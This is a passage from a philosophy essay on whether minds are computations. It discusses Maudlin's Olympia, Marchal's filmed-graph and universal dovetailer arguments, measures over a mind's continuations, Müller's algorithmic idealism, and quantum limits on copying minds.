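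A defender can answer Schweizer by claiming only that the calculator implements addition for numbers of up to six digits, not for all numbers. There is then a definite list of cases it has to get right, as there is for the crossing, whose table has six entries. A brain is also finite, so weak computationalism never needs an unlimited machine. Bishop's finite sets are harder to dismiss. The counterfactual condition alone does not exclude them, so the defender also needs the requirement that the computation's parts map onto separate parts of the physical system.

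Schweizer also objects to the demand that each state cause the next. A person working through a Turing machine's rules on paper writes each line of symbols because she has read the rules and decided to follow them, not because the line above causes it. She could even toss a coin before each step and continue only if it came up heads. Schweizer says that if every toss came up heads, she would still have carried out the computation.

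This seems right about the sum on the page, which is correct however it got there. But Schweizer distinguishes performing a computation once from realising a complete formal system with all its counterfactuals, and a computationalist can say that a mind must do the latter. She can also count the person with the pencil as part of the system, since the earlier lines affect what that person writes next. Schweizer doubts that we could ever describe this influence as a physical regularity that resembles the program.

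Schweizer himself proposes that we stop separating true implementations from false ones and ask which are useful. A calculator is useful because it can tell us something new, whereas we could match the clock to the controller only after working out the controller's run. Usefulness is a sensible test for choosing a calculator, but it can't settle whether the simulated traveller feels pain, because that should not depend on whether anybody finds him useful. For minds, Schweizer also wants physical requirements, such as the ability to produce English sentences that people can understand without decoding them first. A bucket of water can't do this, but neither can a simulation without a loudspeaker, so a computationalist who thinks that the traveller could live in a simulated Moscow can't accept this ability as a condition for being conscious.

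### One circuit, many computations

Even an ordinary circuit can be interpreted as performing more than one computation. When two push-buttons and a bulb are connected in a single loop, the bulb lights only if both buttons are down. The circuit computes AND if "down" and "lit" mean *true*, but it computes OR if "up" and "unlit" mean *true*, because the bulb is unlit whenever at least one button is up. The physicist Stoica argues that all eight ways of assigning *true* and *false* to a gate with two inputs and one output are equally valid. Schweizer concludes from examples like this that there is no objective fact about which computation a device is "actually" performing.

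Mallah points out that a ball can be both round and made of rubber, whoever is looking at it. A circuit can likewise implement several computations at once without any of them depending on the observer. The computationalist needs the patient's new brain to implement the conscious computation and the wall not to, but the brain can implement other computations too. Swapping *true* and *false* also probably doesn't matter to a mind, because the buttons affect the bulb in the same way under either description, and Chalmers thinks a mind depends on this causal pattern.

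Stoica has a stronger argument, based on encryption. Consider a program that keeps its input in memory and counts its steps. Two runs with different inputs can then never reach the same state, so we can write a dictionary that translates each state in one run into the state at the same step of the other, and vice versa. The translation preserves every rule of the program, including the rules for inputs that nobody gave it. Stoica infers that when a computer calculates the result for one input, it also calculates the results for all the others, in encrypted form.

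He demonstrates this with a program for dividing coins. Two friends want to share three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin, worth 60 cents in total. The program checks only the division in which one friend gets everything, and outputs a difference of 60 cents. Stoica then applies a mathematical key to the final state and obtains the result for any other division. For example, if the second friend gets the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin, the difference is zero, so the division is fair.

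In this example, the key subtracts twice the value of the coins that have changed hands from the reported difference: 60 − 2 × (25 + 5) = 0. Anyone who can do that arithmetic can check the division without the program. Stoica expects the objection that decoding amounts to undoing the calculation and redoing it for another input. He answers that he applies the key directly, in a single step. But that step still includes the arithmetic, and he needs a different key for every division.

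Stoica argues that if a mind were a computation, one brain would contain a vast number of minds. While one of them thought of the number seven, others would be thinking of ten or of nothing intelligible, and the incoherent minds would vastly outnumber the coherent ones. You can see that your own mind is fairly coherent, which would be extremely unlikely if minds were computations, so he concludes that yours is almost certainly not one.

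The calculation of probabilities depends on counting every decoding as a mind, and the requirement about parts gives a reason not to. Stoica's dictionary can translate the whole memory at once, so the value of one simulated neuron may depend on every bit in the computer. Mallah's rules are meant to exclude this. Stoica answers that such rules have no place in computer science, because a universal machine can simulate machines whose structure is different from its own. This is a good objection to requiring that the physical system be built like the computation, but Chalmers requires only that we can find a separate portion of the system for each part of the computation. A machine that uses ten squares of tape for every simulated cell meets that requirement.

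Homomorphic encryption is harder to dismiss than some other encodings. It lets a server process a client's encrypted data without decrypting them and return a result that only the client can read. Nobody could tell from the circuits what the data were about, but the server has certainly processed them. If engineers simulated the traveller in this way, a computationalist would have to check whether each neuron still had its own place in the encrypted memory. The answer might depend on the encryption scheme, and it would be odd for a person's experience to depend on that.

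### Olympia

The repair makes a system's computation depend partly on things that never happen. Tim Maudlin's 1989 paper *Computation and Consciousness* argues against computationalism on this basis. The crossing illustrates his argument without yet involving minds.

Suppose an engineer records the controller on a day when nobody presses the button, then replaces it with a tape that plays back the same colours at the same times. On another such day the drivers notice nothing, but pressing the button would have no effect. The engineer then attaches a spare controller for every minute on the tape, each set to the state the original would have reached by that minute. If somebody presses the button, the right spare takes over, so the installation would now respond correctly to every press. But nobody presses the button that day, so the spares do nothing, and the lights would have changed in exactly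 the same way if the spares had been unplugged.

Maudlin's version has a machine that is supposed to be conscious. According to Standish's *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited*, Maudlin named his two machines Klara and Olympia, after a woman and a mechanical doll in E. T. A. Hoffmann's story *Der Sandmann*.

1. Klara is a machine running a program that, according to computationalism, is enough for consciousness. She runs it on one particular input.
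2. Somebody records every state she goes through.
3. Olympia goes through the same states by following the record. Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, describes the hardware Maudlin imagined, in which a hose fills empty tanks with water and empties full ones by knocking out their stoppers.
4. Olympia seems too simple to be conscious. The computationalist can explain why: if one of her states had been different, she would have carried on with the record regardless, so she is not running the program.
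5. Maudlin then attaches a copy of Klara to every step, already advanced to that stage of the calculation. If Olympia's state ever differs from the record, the copy for that step takes over. Olympia now has the right counterfactual behaviour.
6. Her states never differ from the record, so the copies never do anything.

If consciousness requires counterfactual behaviour, connecting the copies makes Olympia conscious and disconnecting them makes her unconscious. Yet the same water flows into the same tanks either way. Maudlin finds it incredible that connecting or disconnecting the copies could change whether she is conscious without changing anything that happens, and concludes that no computational theory of consciousness can be right.

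Critics dispute several steps of the argument. According to *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), the input to a computation has to be an active cause of the activity, and in Olympia it isn't. Each of Klara's states helps to cause the next, whereas the record and the hose cause all of Olympia's. The machines therefore differ in how their actual states come about, as well as in what would have happened otherwise. If the difference in actual causes is what matters for consciousness, Olympia is unconscious whether or not the switch connects the copies.

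This is a promising answer, but it needs a way to tell active causes from other causes. Olympia's builder arranged her tanks to suit one particular input, so that input is part of why she works as she does. Hardcastle objects instead that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the computation that actually takes place.

Colin Klein objects to step 5. Standish reports his point that Olympia is a special case of an *oracle machine*, a Turing machine that can look up answers instead of working them out. Her oracle is the record of Klara's run. Klein thinks a computationalist should not expect this sort of computation to produce consciousness. If he is right, attaching the copies does not turn Olympia into another Klara, even though both would respond to every change in the same way. The computationalist then has to consider how a machine gets from one state to the next,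 as well as whether it reaches the right one.

Klein (2019) also connects Maudlin's argument to the claim that any sufficiently complex object implements any computation. Computationalism needs the counterfactual condition to avoid implying that the rock has a mind, but the condition seems to make whether Olympia has a mind depend on idle copies of Klara.

### The filmed graph

Marchal had reached a similar conclusion a year before Maudlin. His argument, published in French in 1988, starts with an artificial brain and takes it apart. Standish gives the steps:

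1. The brain is a network of simple elements in a glass plate, which signal to one another with light. We suppose that it is having a conscious experience.
2. A camera films the whole network during the experience.
3. Engineers cut some of the connections and project the film back onto the plate. Each element that has lost a signal from its neighbour receives the same light from the projector, so it does what it did before.
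4. They go on until the film does all the work and the connections do none.
5. The plate no longer affects anything, so they take it away. Only the film and the projector are left.
6. The projector's lamp now has no part to play either, so they turn it off. The film still runs through the machine.
7. Motion is relative, so a moving film and a stationary viewer are equivalent to a stationary film and a moving viewer.

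If the experience depended only on the physical states that occur, it should have survived every step. It would then exist only while somebody moved past a strip of film, which is absurd.

Marchal usually applies this to a dream, because a dreaming brain needs no outside input and the film can supply everything. His 2004 paper makes the general point without the film. For any run of a program, engineers can reduce the physical activity as far as they like, and for a dream they can reduce it to nothing. The remaining system would be right only by accident, and only for that run. But Maudlin showed that idle devices can restore the correct counterfactual behaviour without adding any activity.

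Many physicalists will object to the third step. After the engineers cut a connection, an element lights up because of the projector rather than its neighbour. Chalmers and integrated information theory both tie consciousness to causal structure, so on either view the projector changes something important long before anyone removes the plate. The argument works best against someone who thinks only the sequence of physical states matters, whatever causes them.

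Marchal would say that a computationalist cannot be such a person anyway. In the Everything List thread *Maudlin's Computation and Consciousness* (Rudnyi, 2017), he explained how Maudlin's argument differs from the filmed graph. Maudlin concentrates on counterfactuals. The filmed graph assumes we already know that a computation is a special kind of logical relation, which a film does not have. Anyone who objects that the film would not respond to changes can then turn to Maudlin's machine, Olympia.

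Standish finds another weak point in the film's origin, since somebody had to run the original brain to make it. He suggests that the experience belongs to that first run and does not happen again when the film is projected. Marchal can accept this, because his target is the view that ties an experience to the physical activity at a particular time and place. A physicalist who accepts Standish's suggestion still has to explain what was missing when the film was projected.

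### Neurons that follow a script

The filmed graph resembles the operation on Joe, the man whose neurons surgeons replace with chips while he watches basketball. Mallah describes how Bishop uses that operation against Chalmers. In Bishop's version, the surgeons replace the neurons with devices that ignore their input and produce a fixed series of signals, which happens to match what the neurons would have done that evening. Joe still cheers at the same moments. Bishop argues that if Joe's experience could not fade when he got ordinary chips, it should not fade now, even once his whole brain consists of these devices. If he is still conscious, then counterfactuals don't matter to consciousness, and computationalists can no longer use them to rule out minds in rocks.

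Mallah replies with an operation in which surgeons remove Joe's neurons one at a time without replacing them. By extraordinary luck, the remaining neurons receive exactly the signals that the missing ones would have sent. What is left of his brain behaves as it did before, so he can never make a mental note that anything has changed. But eventually the surgeons have removed all the neurons he used for seeing, and later only a handful of cells remain, which cannot be experiencing a basketball game. So experience can disappear without the person being able to notice, and the same might happen to the man with the scripts.

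This defends the counterfactual condition but undermines Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement. If people can lose their experience without noticing, Joe might have lost his when he got the ordinary chips. Mallah accepts that this removes one of the main arguments for computationalism.

A defender of Chalmers may be able to keep both by distinguishing the patients. With ordinary chips, Joe would answer any question sensibly, but with scripts he would do so only if the question happened to be one the script provides for. If his neighbour offered him peanuts, for example, he would go on praising the referee. Chalmers's argument is about a *rational* man, and the man with the scripts is hardly rational. But Bishop can reply that nobody offers him peanuts, so his irrationality again depends on something that never happens.

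### Three claims that conflict

Olympia and the filmed graph both bring out a conflict between three claims:

- **Computation:** a system is conscious if and only if it runs the right kind of computation.
- **Time and place:** an experience depends on the physical system that is active when and where the experience occurs.
- **Idle parts:** parts that do nothing during an experience make no difference to it.

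The first claim excludes the clock only if it includes the counterfactual condition. Olympia then runs the program when the copies are connected but not when they are disconnected, so she is conscious in one case and not in the other. Under the second claim, something about the machine in front of us must explain this difference. But the only physical difference is in the idle copies, which we must ignore under the third claim.

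| | What they reject | What they say about Olympia |
|---|---|---|
| Maudlin | Computation | The switch can't matter, so consciousness isn't computation |
| Marchal | Time and place | No physical activity produces the experience |
| Mallah | Idle parts | The copies matter even though they never take over |
| Standish | That the copies are idle, if there are many worlds | They are at work in other branches of the universe |
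| Klein | That Olympia runs the right kind of computation | She looks up her states instead of working them out |

Maudlin's choice is the simplest, but it leaves open what consciousness depends on instead. Physicalists who offer their own theories may also have to let it depend on idle parts. In integrated information theory, which tests a system by cutting its wires, consciousness depends partly on what the parts would do in states they are not in. Disabling a silent neuron could therefore change an experience, which should worry anyone who finds Maudlin's switch incredible.

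Mallah tries to make the idle parts seem less mysterious by pointing out that a part that never takes over still obeys the laws of physics, even when the forces on it cancel out. In Maudlin's machine, for example, a stopper that stays in its tank is holding back water. On a day without smoke, a smoke alarm with a flat battery hangs on the ceiling just as a working one does, but only the working one is monitoring the room. If being conscious is like monitoring, an idle part can make a difference to consciousness. But a headache seems to be something that is happening, and it is harder to believe that it consists partly of a readiness to do something else.

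Idle parts can't always matter, as Mallah's own example shows. Suppose an ordinary computer is running a conscious program, and engineers attach a monitor that would force the computer back to a prepared list of states if it ever departed from them. The computer never departs from the list, so the monitor never intervenes. The combined system has the wrong counterfactual behaviour, since it would follow the list whatever happened, but it would be strange if attaching the monitor had made the computer unconscious. Mallah therefore leaves the monitor out of the mapping and treats whatever it does as a fixed input to the computer.

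Mallah warns that we can't always be so generous, or trivial systems would qualify too. Suppose a row of switches happens to show the correct answer to a difficult problem. Bob would correct the switches if the problem were different, but he never touches them. We could describe the switches and Bob together as a system that would always get the answer right, but the switches haven't computed anything. Mallah says a system can be conscious if its computation is "closely related" to a conscious one, and that the switches are not close enough. He gives no general test of closeness, so his account of idle parts is less exact than his account of independent ones.

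Standish's proposal relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. If every possibility occurs in some branch of the universe, then in some branches noise disturbs Olympia's states and a copy of Klara takes over, so the copies are not idle when we consider all the branches together. But Olympia's consciousness in this branch then depends on events in branches that have no noticeable effect on this one, whereas most physicalists mean that consciousness depends on the physical system in front of us. Standish thinks the conflict remains in a single universe.

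He also considers a solution that does not require many worlds. Perhaps a computation can be conscious only if it receives input, such as random noise, from an environment that is not itself computational. A machine running a fixed program without input would then not be conscious, and there would be no experience for the film to replay. Dreams are not a counterexample, because random activity in the sleeping brain could supply the noise. But the proposal would also imply that a traveller simulated with his surroundings on a computer with no outside input is not conscious, whereas Marchal's sixth step assumes that he is.

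None of this gives the patient much reason to worry about an ordinary digital brain. It would respond to new situations rather than replay a recording, and its parts would interact as the program requires. It would count as running the program on both Chalmers's account and Mallah's. The difficulty is explaining why it counts without also counting the clock or implying that disconnecting a cable could end somebody's experience.

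Marchal thinks that no physical account can do this. He keeps the claim about computation but does not locate the experience in any machine. On his view, the pain I feel at a certain time and place belongs to a type of computation, and these types exist in arithmetic whether or not anything physical carries them out. He then argues that arithmetic must explain the physical world itself. A computationalist who accepts Klein's objection to Olympia, or who denies that the projector can take over the neurons' role, does not yet have a reason to agree with him.

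## If the mind is a computation, is matter still needed?

Marchal invented the traveller to argue that if weak computationalism and arithmetical realism are both true, the laws of physics follow from facts about computations, and a physical universe underneath them would explain nothing. The five journeys were meant to establish what the traveller should expect. Steps 6 to 8 of the 2004 argument extend this reasoning to everybody, including people who have never been scanned.

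### Arriving in a simulation

In step 6, computers in Washington and Moscow simulate the traveller and the city around him, and nobody rebuilds his body. The simulated city doesn't have to be perfect, because Marchal's argument requires only that it can fool the traveller for some finite time. The engineers can extend that time by adding more detail.

The man in the simulated Washington writes "I am in Washington", as before. Marchal concludes that simulating the arrivals does not change the traveller's chances, just as the one-year delay did not. He draws the general rule that what the traveller should expect does not depend on when or where he is rebuilt, or on whether his new surroundings are real or virtual. Someone who holds the implementation-dependent view will reject this step.

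### A program that runs every program

Step 7 needs a program that would rebuild the traveller infinitely many times. The universal dovetailer does this by running every possible program. It can't finish each program before starting the next, because some programs never finish. If one program kept adding 1 to a number forever, for example, the programs after it would never start.

Programmers cannot solve this by deleting the endless programs in advance. Marchal gives the standard proof. Suppose a mechanical method could list all the programs that turn one number into another and always finish, as P₁, P₂, P₃, and so on. We could then write a program *g* that takes a number *n*, runs Pₙ on *n* and adds 1 to the result. Since every Pₙ always finishes, so does *g*, and *g* must be on the list. Say *g* is P₅₇. Then P₅₇(57) = P₅₇(57) + 1, which is impossible. So no mechanical method can produce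 the list. No mechanical test can reliably pick out the programs that always finish either, because we could use it to produce the list.

The dovetailer gets round the problem by switching between programs:

| Round | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | step 1 | | | |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | | |
| 3 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | |
| 4 | step 4 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 |

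After four rounds the dovetailer has run ten steps: four of program 1, three of program 2, two of program 3 and one of program 4. An endless program can't block the others, because it gets only one step per round. Every step of every program runs eventually. Step 1,000 of program 50, for example, runs in round 1,049. To cover different inputs, the dovetailer can list each pair of program and input separately. Standish points out in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* that we could start a dovetailer on an ordinary computer today, though we would never get past a short initial part of its run.

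If the traveller's mind is a computation, a dovetailer that runs forever will reach the state he was in when he pressed the button in Helsinki. It will do so infinitely many times, because infinitely many programs pass through that state. We can always make another by adding useless instructions to an existing one. In some of these programs he goes on to see Washington, in others Moscow, and in others things that have never happened on Earth.

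### Dropping a pen

Suppose somebody has built a dovetailer that will run forever, and you are about to let go of a pen. A physicist would predict that the pen will fall. But if your mind is a computation, the dovetailer also reaches your present state infinitely often, and it computes continuations in which the pen falls and others in which it hovers or turns green. By Marchal's rule, it makes no difference that these continuations are virtual or that some come billions of years later. You are like a traveller with infinitely many arrivals, and what you should expect depends on all of them.

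If you can still rely on the pen to fall, it must be because it falls in nearly all of your continuations, in some sense of "nearly all". Marchal infers that the laws of physics describe what is typical of these continuations. To derive the laws, he would need a measure, which gives weights to sets of continuations, much as a probability does. He can also now drop the assumption that everything relevant to the mind is in the skull, because if your mind depends on the whole galaxy, the dovetailer will simulate the galaxy too.

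This step relies heavily on the journey that leaves the original alive. Your body is intact while the dovetailer rebuilds you elsewhere, so someone who thinks the man still in Helsinki should have expected to stay there will also say that you should expect to stay where you are when you drop the pen. Clark would object that you are not uncertain about anything, since you know all the continuations occur. But he would still have to explain why betting that the pen will fall is sensible.

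### A universe that is too small

A physicalist can reject the argument at step 7 by saying that the universe is too small, or won't last long enough, to run the dovetailer. Your only continuations would then be those that ordinary physical processes produce, and the argument would not undermine physics. Marchal calls this ad hoc but admits it is logically possible. It seems more reasonable than he suggests, since nobody has found an endless dovetailer and even an infinite universe might not contain one. In his 2000 posting, Marchal lists the existence of a running dovetailer as a separate assumption, to be removed later.

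Standish notes that a finite universe would be enough if it could run the dovetailer until every experience possible in a human lifetime had occurred, though it would still have to be immense. He associates the physicalist's escape with ultrafinitism, a strict view in the philosophy of mathematics, because in a small universe there would be a largest number that anything ever computes. But one can believe that there are infinitely many numbers and that computers will only ever reach finitely many of them.

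Step 8 is meant to answer the objection that the universe may be too small to run the dovetailer. Using the filmed graph and Maudlin's Olympia, Marchal argues that an experience belongs to a type of computation and not to any physical activity. If so, the size of the universe doesn't matter, because arithmetic already contains a description of everything the dovetailer does. We can write the record of a program's run as one long number. The statement "program 50 is in state 7 after 1,000 steps" then becomes a statement that there is a number with certain properties, and anyone could check those properties by calculation. According to arithmetical realism, this statement is true or false whether or not a machine ever runs program 50. Marchal concludes that the traveller can't distinguish an arithmetical Washington from a simulated one, just as the traveller can't distinguish a simulated one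 from the real one.

In 2000 Marchal also offered a shortcut using Ockham's razor, the principle that we should not assume more things than we need. If computations alone explain why we observe physical laws, we don't need to assume a physical universe. But we can apply the razor only once we have that explanation, and step 7 shows at most that we need one.

### Does anything happen in arithmetic?

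The simplest objection to step 8 is that a statement of arithmetic can be true without any process taking place. It can be true that White can force checkmate in twelve moves from a certain chess position, but that doesn't mean anybody has been checkmated. Similarly, it can be true that program 50 would reach a certain state after 1,000 steps even if nothing ever runs it. For Chalmers, a mind requires a physical system whose states cause one another in the right pattern. Numbers don't cause anything, so he can accept every truth about program 50 without believing that arithmetic contains anyone's experience.

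A defender of Marchal can reply that arithmetic includes the order of the steps, and that the traveller needs only that order for a sense of time. He would not notice a year's gap between two steps, so perhaps he would not notice if the steps never took place. But this reply assumes that arithmetic contains a traveller who could notice, which the objection denies. Marchal's arithmetical realism is only the claim that arithmetical statements are true. Marchal needs the filmed graph argument to get from their truth to somebody's experience.

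### White noise and white rabbits

Even if we accept all eight steps, we still have no laws of physics. Marchal says his argument shows only that we must derive those laws from the continuations, not how to calculate the weights. His own attempts show how hard this is.

Suppose that engineers load the traveller's scan into ten simulations, one of Washington and nine identical ones of Moscow. If only differences that a traveller could notice matter, his chance of finding himself in Moscow is 1/2, rather than the 9/10 he would get by counting simulations. The nine men in Moscow have identical experiences and write identical diaries, so none of them could tell whether there are nine simulations of Moscow or one.

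If we count this way for the dovetailer, each possible next state of your mind counts once, however many programs lead to it. If your senses delivered just 100 on-or-off signals, there would be 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰, all equally likely. Nearly all of these patterns have no order, like the snow on an untuned television, so you should expect to see white noise whatever you do. We don't see this, so Marchal concludes that either computationalism is false or this way of counting is wrong.

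He chooses to change the counting by giving weights to whole histories instead of single states. The measure then has to make "white rabbits" rare. The mailing list uses this name for continuations in which the world behaves normally until something absurd happens.

Marchal also considers how long a history is. If it includes every step, some histories end and others go on forever. Those that end can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but there are at least as many endless ones as there are real numbers, which is a larger infinity. He infers that the histories that end have no weight, and that we are all immortal from our own point of view. But the sizes of the two sets do not establish this. A lottery that draws a whole number, for example, gives all its weight to a set that can be numbered in the same way. We would need to know the measure to say that the endless histories have all the weight.

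Another complication is that histories can merge when people forget what distinguished their pasts. Marchal wrote in 2000 that he had never managed to define the relation his probability formula required.

Standish proposes a measure of experiences in an appendix. He gives an ℓ-bit program a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so a 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program has a weight of about one millionth. The weight of an experience is the total weight of all programs that eventually run a suitable computation. The weights of all experiences probably add up to infinity, but Standish says the ratio between one moment's weight and the next moment's is well defined.

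These ratios can add up to more than 1, because a dovetailer runs every continuation of the present moment and its weight counts towards each of them. They need rescaling before the traveller can use them as probabilities. Standish also does not derive any physical law from his measure, so it is not yet known whether white rabbits are rare under it.

A computationalist can instead weight computations by their physical implementations. *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics* (2007) makes the measure of a type of conscious computation proportional to the number of times physical systems implement it. This approach has its own counting problems. If one conscious computation simulates another, the same experience could count twice, so the proposal excludes any computation that is conscious merely because it simulates another conscious one. A large or flexible system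 may also seem to run a single computation many times, so the proposal counts only independent implementations.

### An argument that runs in both directions

Marchal says readers who find his conclusion absurd can treat the argument as a refutation of computationalism, and mentions that Gilles Henri, a member of the list, did so. This is a fair reading. The premises of a valid argument can't all be true unless its conclusion is, so together they can't be more probable than the conclusion. A reader who thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that physics comes from arithmetic should give the premises combined at most a 5 per cent chance of being true.

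But she does not have to give up weak computationalism. She can keep her belief in matter and still say yes to the doctor if she rejects arithmetical realism, the rule about what the traveller should expect, or the claim that experiences do not depend on any physical activity.

Standish accepts most of the argument but thinks the conflict with materialism arises only if there is a single universe, because Olympia's spare parts are not idle in a quantum multiverse. Someone who believes in a single universe has to give up either computationalism or materialism.

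Standish thinks that the multiverse does not ultimately preserve a role for matter, because every possible human experience occurs somewhere in it, which makes it big enough for the argument of step 7 to apply. What we observe then depends on the properties of computation in general and not on what runs it. The underlying machine could be made of cogs, or of pebbles that a child moves around according to a rule. Standish calls this barrier between us and the underlying reality a "Turing curtain".

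This conclusion is premature. Suppose a quantum measurement has a 90 per cent chance of one result and a 10 per cent chance of another. Each result occurs in some branch, but physicists use the laws of the multiverse to calculate that we should expect the first. Standish expects the physical details to make only a subtle difference to the dovetailer's weights. To show this, he would have to compare the two sets of weights, and he has not derived any quantum probabilities from his measure. Until somebody does, a physicalist can say that the multiverse contains all the experiences but its physics determines which ones are likely.

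### Comparing a machine's logic with quantum logic

Since he could not find the measure directly, Marchal turned to logic. He imagined an ideal machine that knows basic arithmetic and believes nothing false about itself. By Gödel's theorem, it cannot prove its own consistency. In 1976 the logician Robert Solovay found the exact rules for what such a machine can prove about its own proofs and for what is true about them, including what it cannot prove.

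Marchal uses these rules to define a kind of physical certainty, in which a statement is certain if it is true in every continuation and there is at least one continuation. He translates this as "the machine proves it, and it is consistent with the machine's beliefs", and applies it to statements that the dovetailer could verify. The resulting logic shares a formula with systems related to quantum logic. Birkhoff and von Neumann developed quantum logic for yes-or-no measurements in quantum physics. In quantum logic, unlike in ordinary logic, "A and (B or C)" is not always equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)".

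Marchal presents this as the beginning of a confirmation, and claims that it makes computationalism testable. If the machine's logic and the logic of real measurements disagree, computationalism is false. So far the test is weak. He obtains three quantum-like logics instead of one, and physicists have many versions of quantum logic to compare them with. He doesn't know whether his logics violate Bell's inequalities, as real quantum systems do. These inequalities limit how strongly distant measurements can agree. Marchal says he can't yet tell whether the result is good or bad news for computationalism. A shared formula would be better evidence if he had also shown that few logics unrelated to physics contain it.

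Others have approached the same problem differently. Standish agrees that physics must come from computation but bases his measure on the lengths of programs. The physicist Markus Müller, who cites two of Marchal's early papers, from 1988 and 1991, also uses program length.

### Müller's world without matter

Müller's *Law without law* (2017, published in *Quantum* in 2020) starts from the traveller's question, "What will I see next?" Müller represents everything an observer perceives and remembers at a given moment as a finite string of 0s and 1s. His postulates do not include an external world. The central one is that the chance of each possible next bit depends only on the string so far.

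The chances come from algorithmic probability, which is the probability that a universal computer's output begins with a particular string when each bit of its program is chosen by a coin toss. A million zeros in a row is fairly likely because a short program can print them, while a patternless string of a thousand bits is extremely unlikely because the program more or less has to contain the whole string. An observer whose string has followed a simple pattern will therefore probably see the pattern continue. If all *n* bits so far have been 1s, the chance that the next is a 0 is roughly 1/*n* for most values of *n*.

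This keeps white rabbits rare, since a history with an arbitrary exception usually takes longer to describe than one without. But Müller postulates the measure, whereas Marchal hoped to derive it from computationalism. Someone who believes in matter can therefore reject Müller's postulate without changing her beliefs about minds.

He still proves surprising results from that starting point. One theorem says that if a program can check for a regularity, and the regularity has held for long enough, it will very probably continue. Another says that if the shortest description of a probabilistic law that a computer could calculate is *K* bits long, the observer's chances will come to match that law with a probability of at least 2^(−*K*). This minimum is about one in a million for a law of 20 bits and one in a trillion for a law of 40 bits, so simple laws have an advantage. An observer whose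 chances match a simple law can make predictions by treating herself as a small part of a larger computation that began in a simple state. Müller compares this to living in a universe that began with a Big Bang. He does not know whether every observer's chances settle down to some law.

He also needs to explain why different observers seem to share a world. Suppose Alice is almost certain to see her friend Bob watch the sun rise tomorrow. Bob's chance of seeing it depends on his string, and the postulates don't require the two chances to agree. Müller proves they get closer as Bob's string grows, provided Bob lives forever in Alice's world and never forgets anything. If his string is too short, the chances may differ greatly. Alice may then watch a Bob who sees the sunrise, while the Bob she knew has probably gone on to see something else. Müller calls this possibility a "probabilistic zombie".

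The theory has gaps that matter for the traveller. Its observers only ever gain bits, so it can't deal properly with forgetting. Different universal computers also give different probabilities, and Müller counts as a prediction only what holds for all of them, so the postulates don't give a definite probability that the traveller will find himself in Washington. He can't get one just by counting booths, because his chances depend only on his own state. Müller has also become more cautious about quantum physics. In a 2019 preprint he said that the theory predicts violations of Bell's inequalities, but in the published abstract he says only that it might help to explain them.

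In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) describes a dying patient who has paid a company to scan his brain and simulate him. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor, a physicalist, says this is not a real question, because the only facts are that there is a human being now and there will be a computer running a simulation later. Clark would probably agree with the doctor. Müller thinks the patient is asking about something real, even though only the patient could ever check the answer. He also claims that switching off a simulation does not generally end the experiences of the people in it, since on his view the chances of what they experience next never depended on the computer.

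Some people who work on the theory make weaker claims for it. A revised version of *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) withdraws conclusions about personal identity that did not follow from the postulates, and describes the approach as a research programme that has not yet settled the problems it addresses.

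## Could a digital mind be copied, and how many minds would there be?

A computationalist who still believes in matter thinks a digital mind has experiences only while a machine runs it. Unlike a surgeon operating on a brain, the machine's owner could stop the mind between two steps, save its complete state to a disk, copy the file, and start any copy a year later from exactly where the original stopped. If the program uses no randomness, two runs with the same starting state and inputs will match at every step.

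### What a scanner can copy

Getting a person into the computer may be harder, because quantum mechanics limits what a scanner can copy. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. An electron's spin can be up, down or a superposition of the two, written *a*·up + *b*·down, where *a* and *b* determine how likely each result is when someone measures it. Suppose a copier works perfectly on electrons that are definitely up or definitely down, and makes a blank electron match the first:

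- up, blank → up, up
- down, blank → down, down

In quantum mechanics, each part of a superposition develops just as it would alone. Given a superposition, the copier therefore produces *a*·(up, up) + *b*·(down, down). But two independent copies would be:

(*a*·up + *b*·down) × (*a*·up + *b*·down) = *a*²·(up, up) + *ab*·(up, down) + *ab*·(down, up) + *b*²·(down, down)

The results agree only if *a* or *b* is zero, so the copier fails for every superposition of up and down. This is the no-cloning theorem. Measuring the electron first doesn't help, because it gives only "up" or "down" and destroys the superposition. Engineers who already know *a* and *b* can prepare as many such electrons as they like, so the theorem applies only to unknown states.

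Nobody knows the exact quantum state of a living brain, so the duplication works only if the traveller's substitution level lies above the quantum details. Aaronson (2016), in *The No-Cloning Theorem and the Human Condition*, considers the alternative, that each of us contains tiny but essential details that nobody could copy. The traveller could then still go to Mars by quantum teleportation, which moves an unknown state from one place to another but destroys the original. The simple journey to Washington would also be possible, but not the duplication or the journey that leaves the original alive. Scanners could still make very realistic copies of the traveller, but those copies might not be him.

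Aaronson offers this as speculation in an after-dinner talk and says he doesn't know whether it is true. He suggests that the theorem would matter if a copy had to be correct down to the molecules. That doesn't follow, because a scan could record each molecule's position quite precisely without capturing its exact quantum state. The quantum state of a warm brain also changes constantly, and people survive the changes. A defender could say that what matters is one unbroken history that nobody has copied, but a computationalist has no reason to accept that.

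Even if the theorem rules out uploading people to computers, it would not rule out copying a mind that already runs on an ordinary computer. It might rule out copying a mind that runs on a quantum computer. Aaronson describes research on quantum software that a customer could run but not copy, though in 2016 he had candidate schemes only for very special programs, such as one that checks a password.

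### Knight's argument against copying

Knight (2025), in *The Incompatibility of Special Relativity and Conscious State Duplication*, argues that if a conscious state belongs to a person who persists through time, nobody can copy it. He shows that three assumptions lead to a contradiction:

- **Supervenience:** a certain physical state is enough to produce a certain person's conscious state.
- **Identity:** if that physical state develops into another one that produces a conscious state, the later conscious state belongs to the same person.
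- **Copiability:** someone can recreate the physical state elsewhere without preventing other copies from developing.

Suppose a machine scans and destroys Alice, and two other machines rebuild her in different parts of space. They are so far apart that no signal can pass between them before each copy opens her eyes and sees different stars. By the first two assumptions, each copy is Alice. Knight asks which stars Alice sees, and rules out every answer:

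1. She can't see neither view, because each copy would have been enough on its own and the other can't affect it.
2. She can't see both, because what she experiences in one place can't depend on what happens in the other.
3. She can't see only one, because nothing could select it. She can't become whichever copy came first, because according to special relativity there is no observer-independent fact about which came first.

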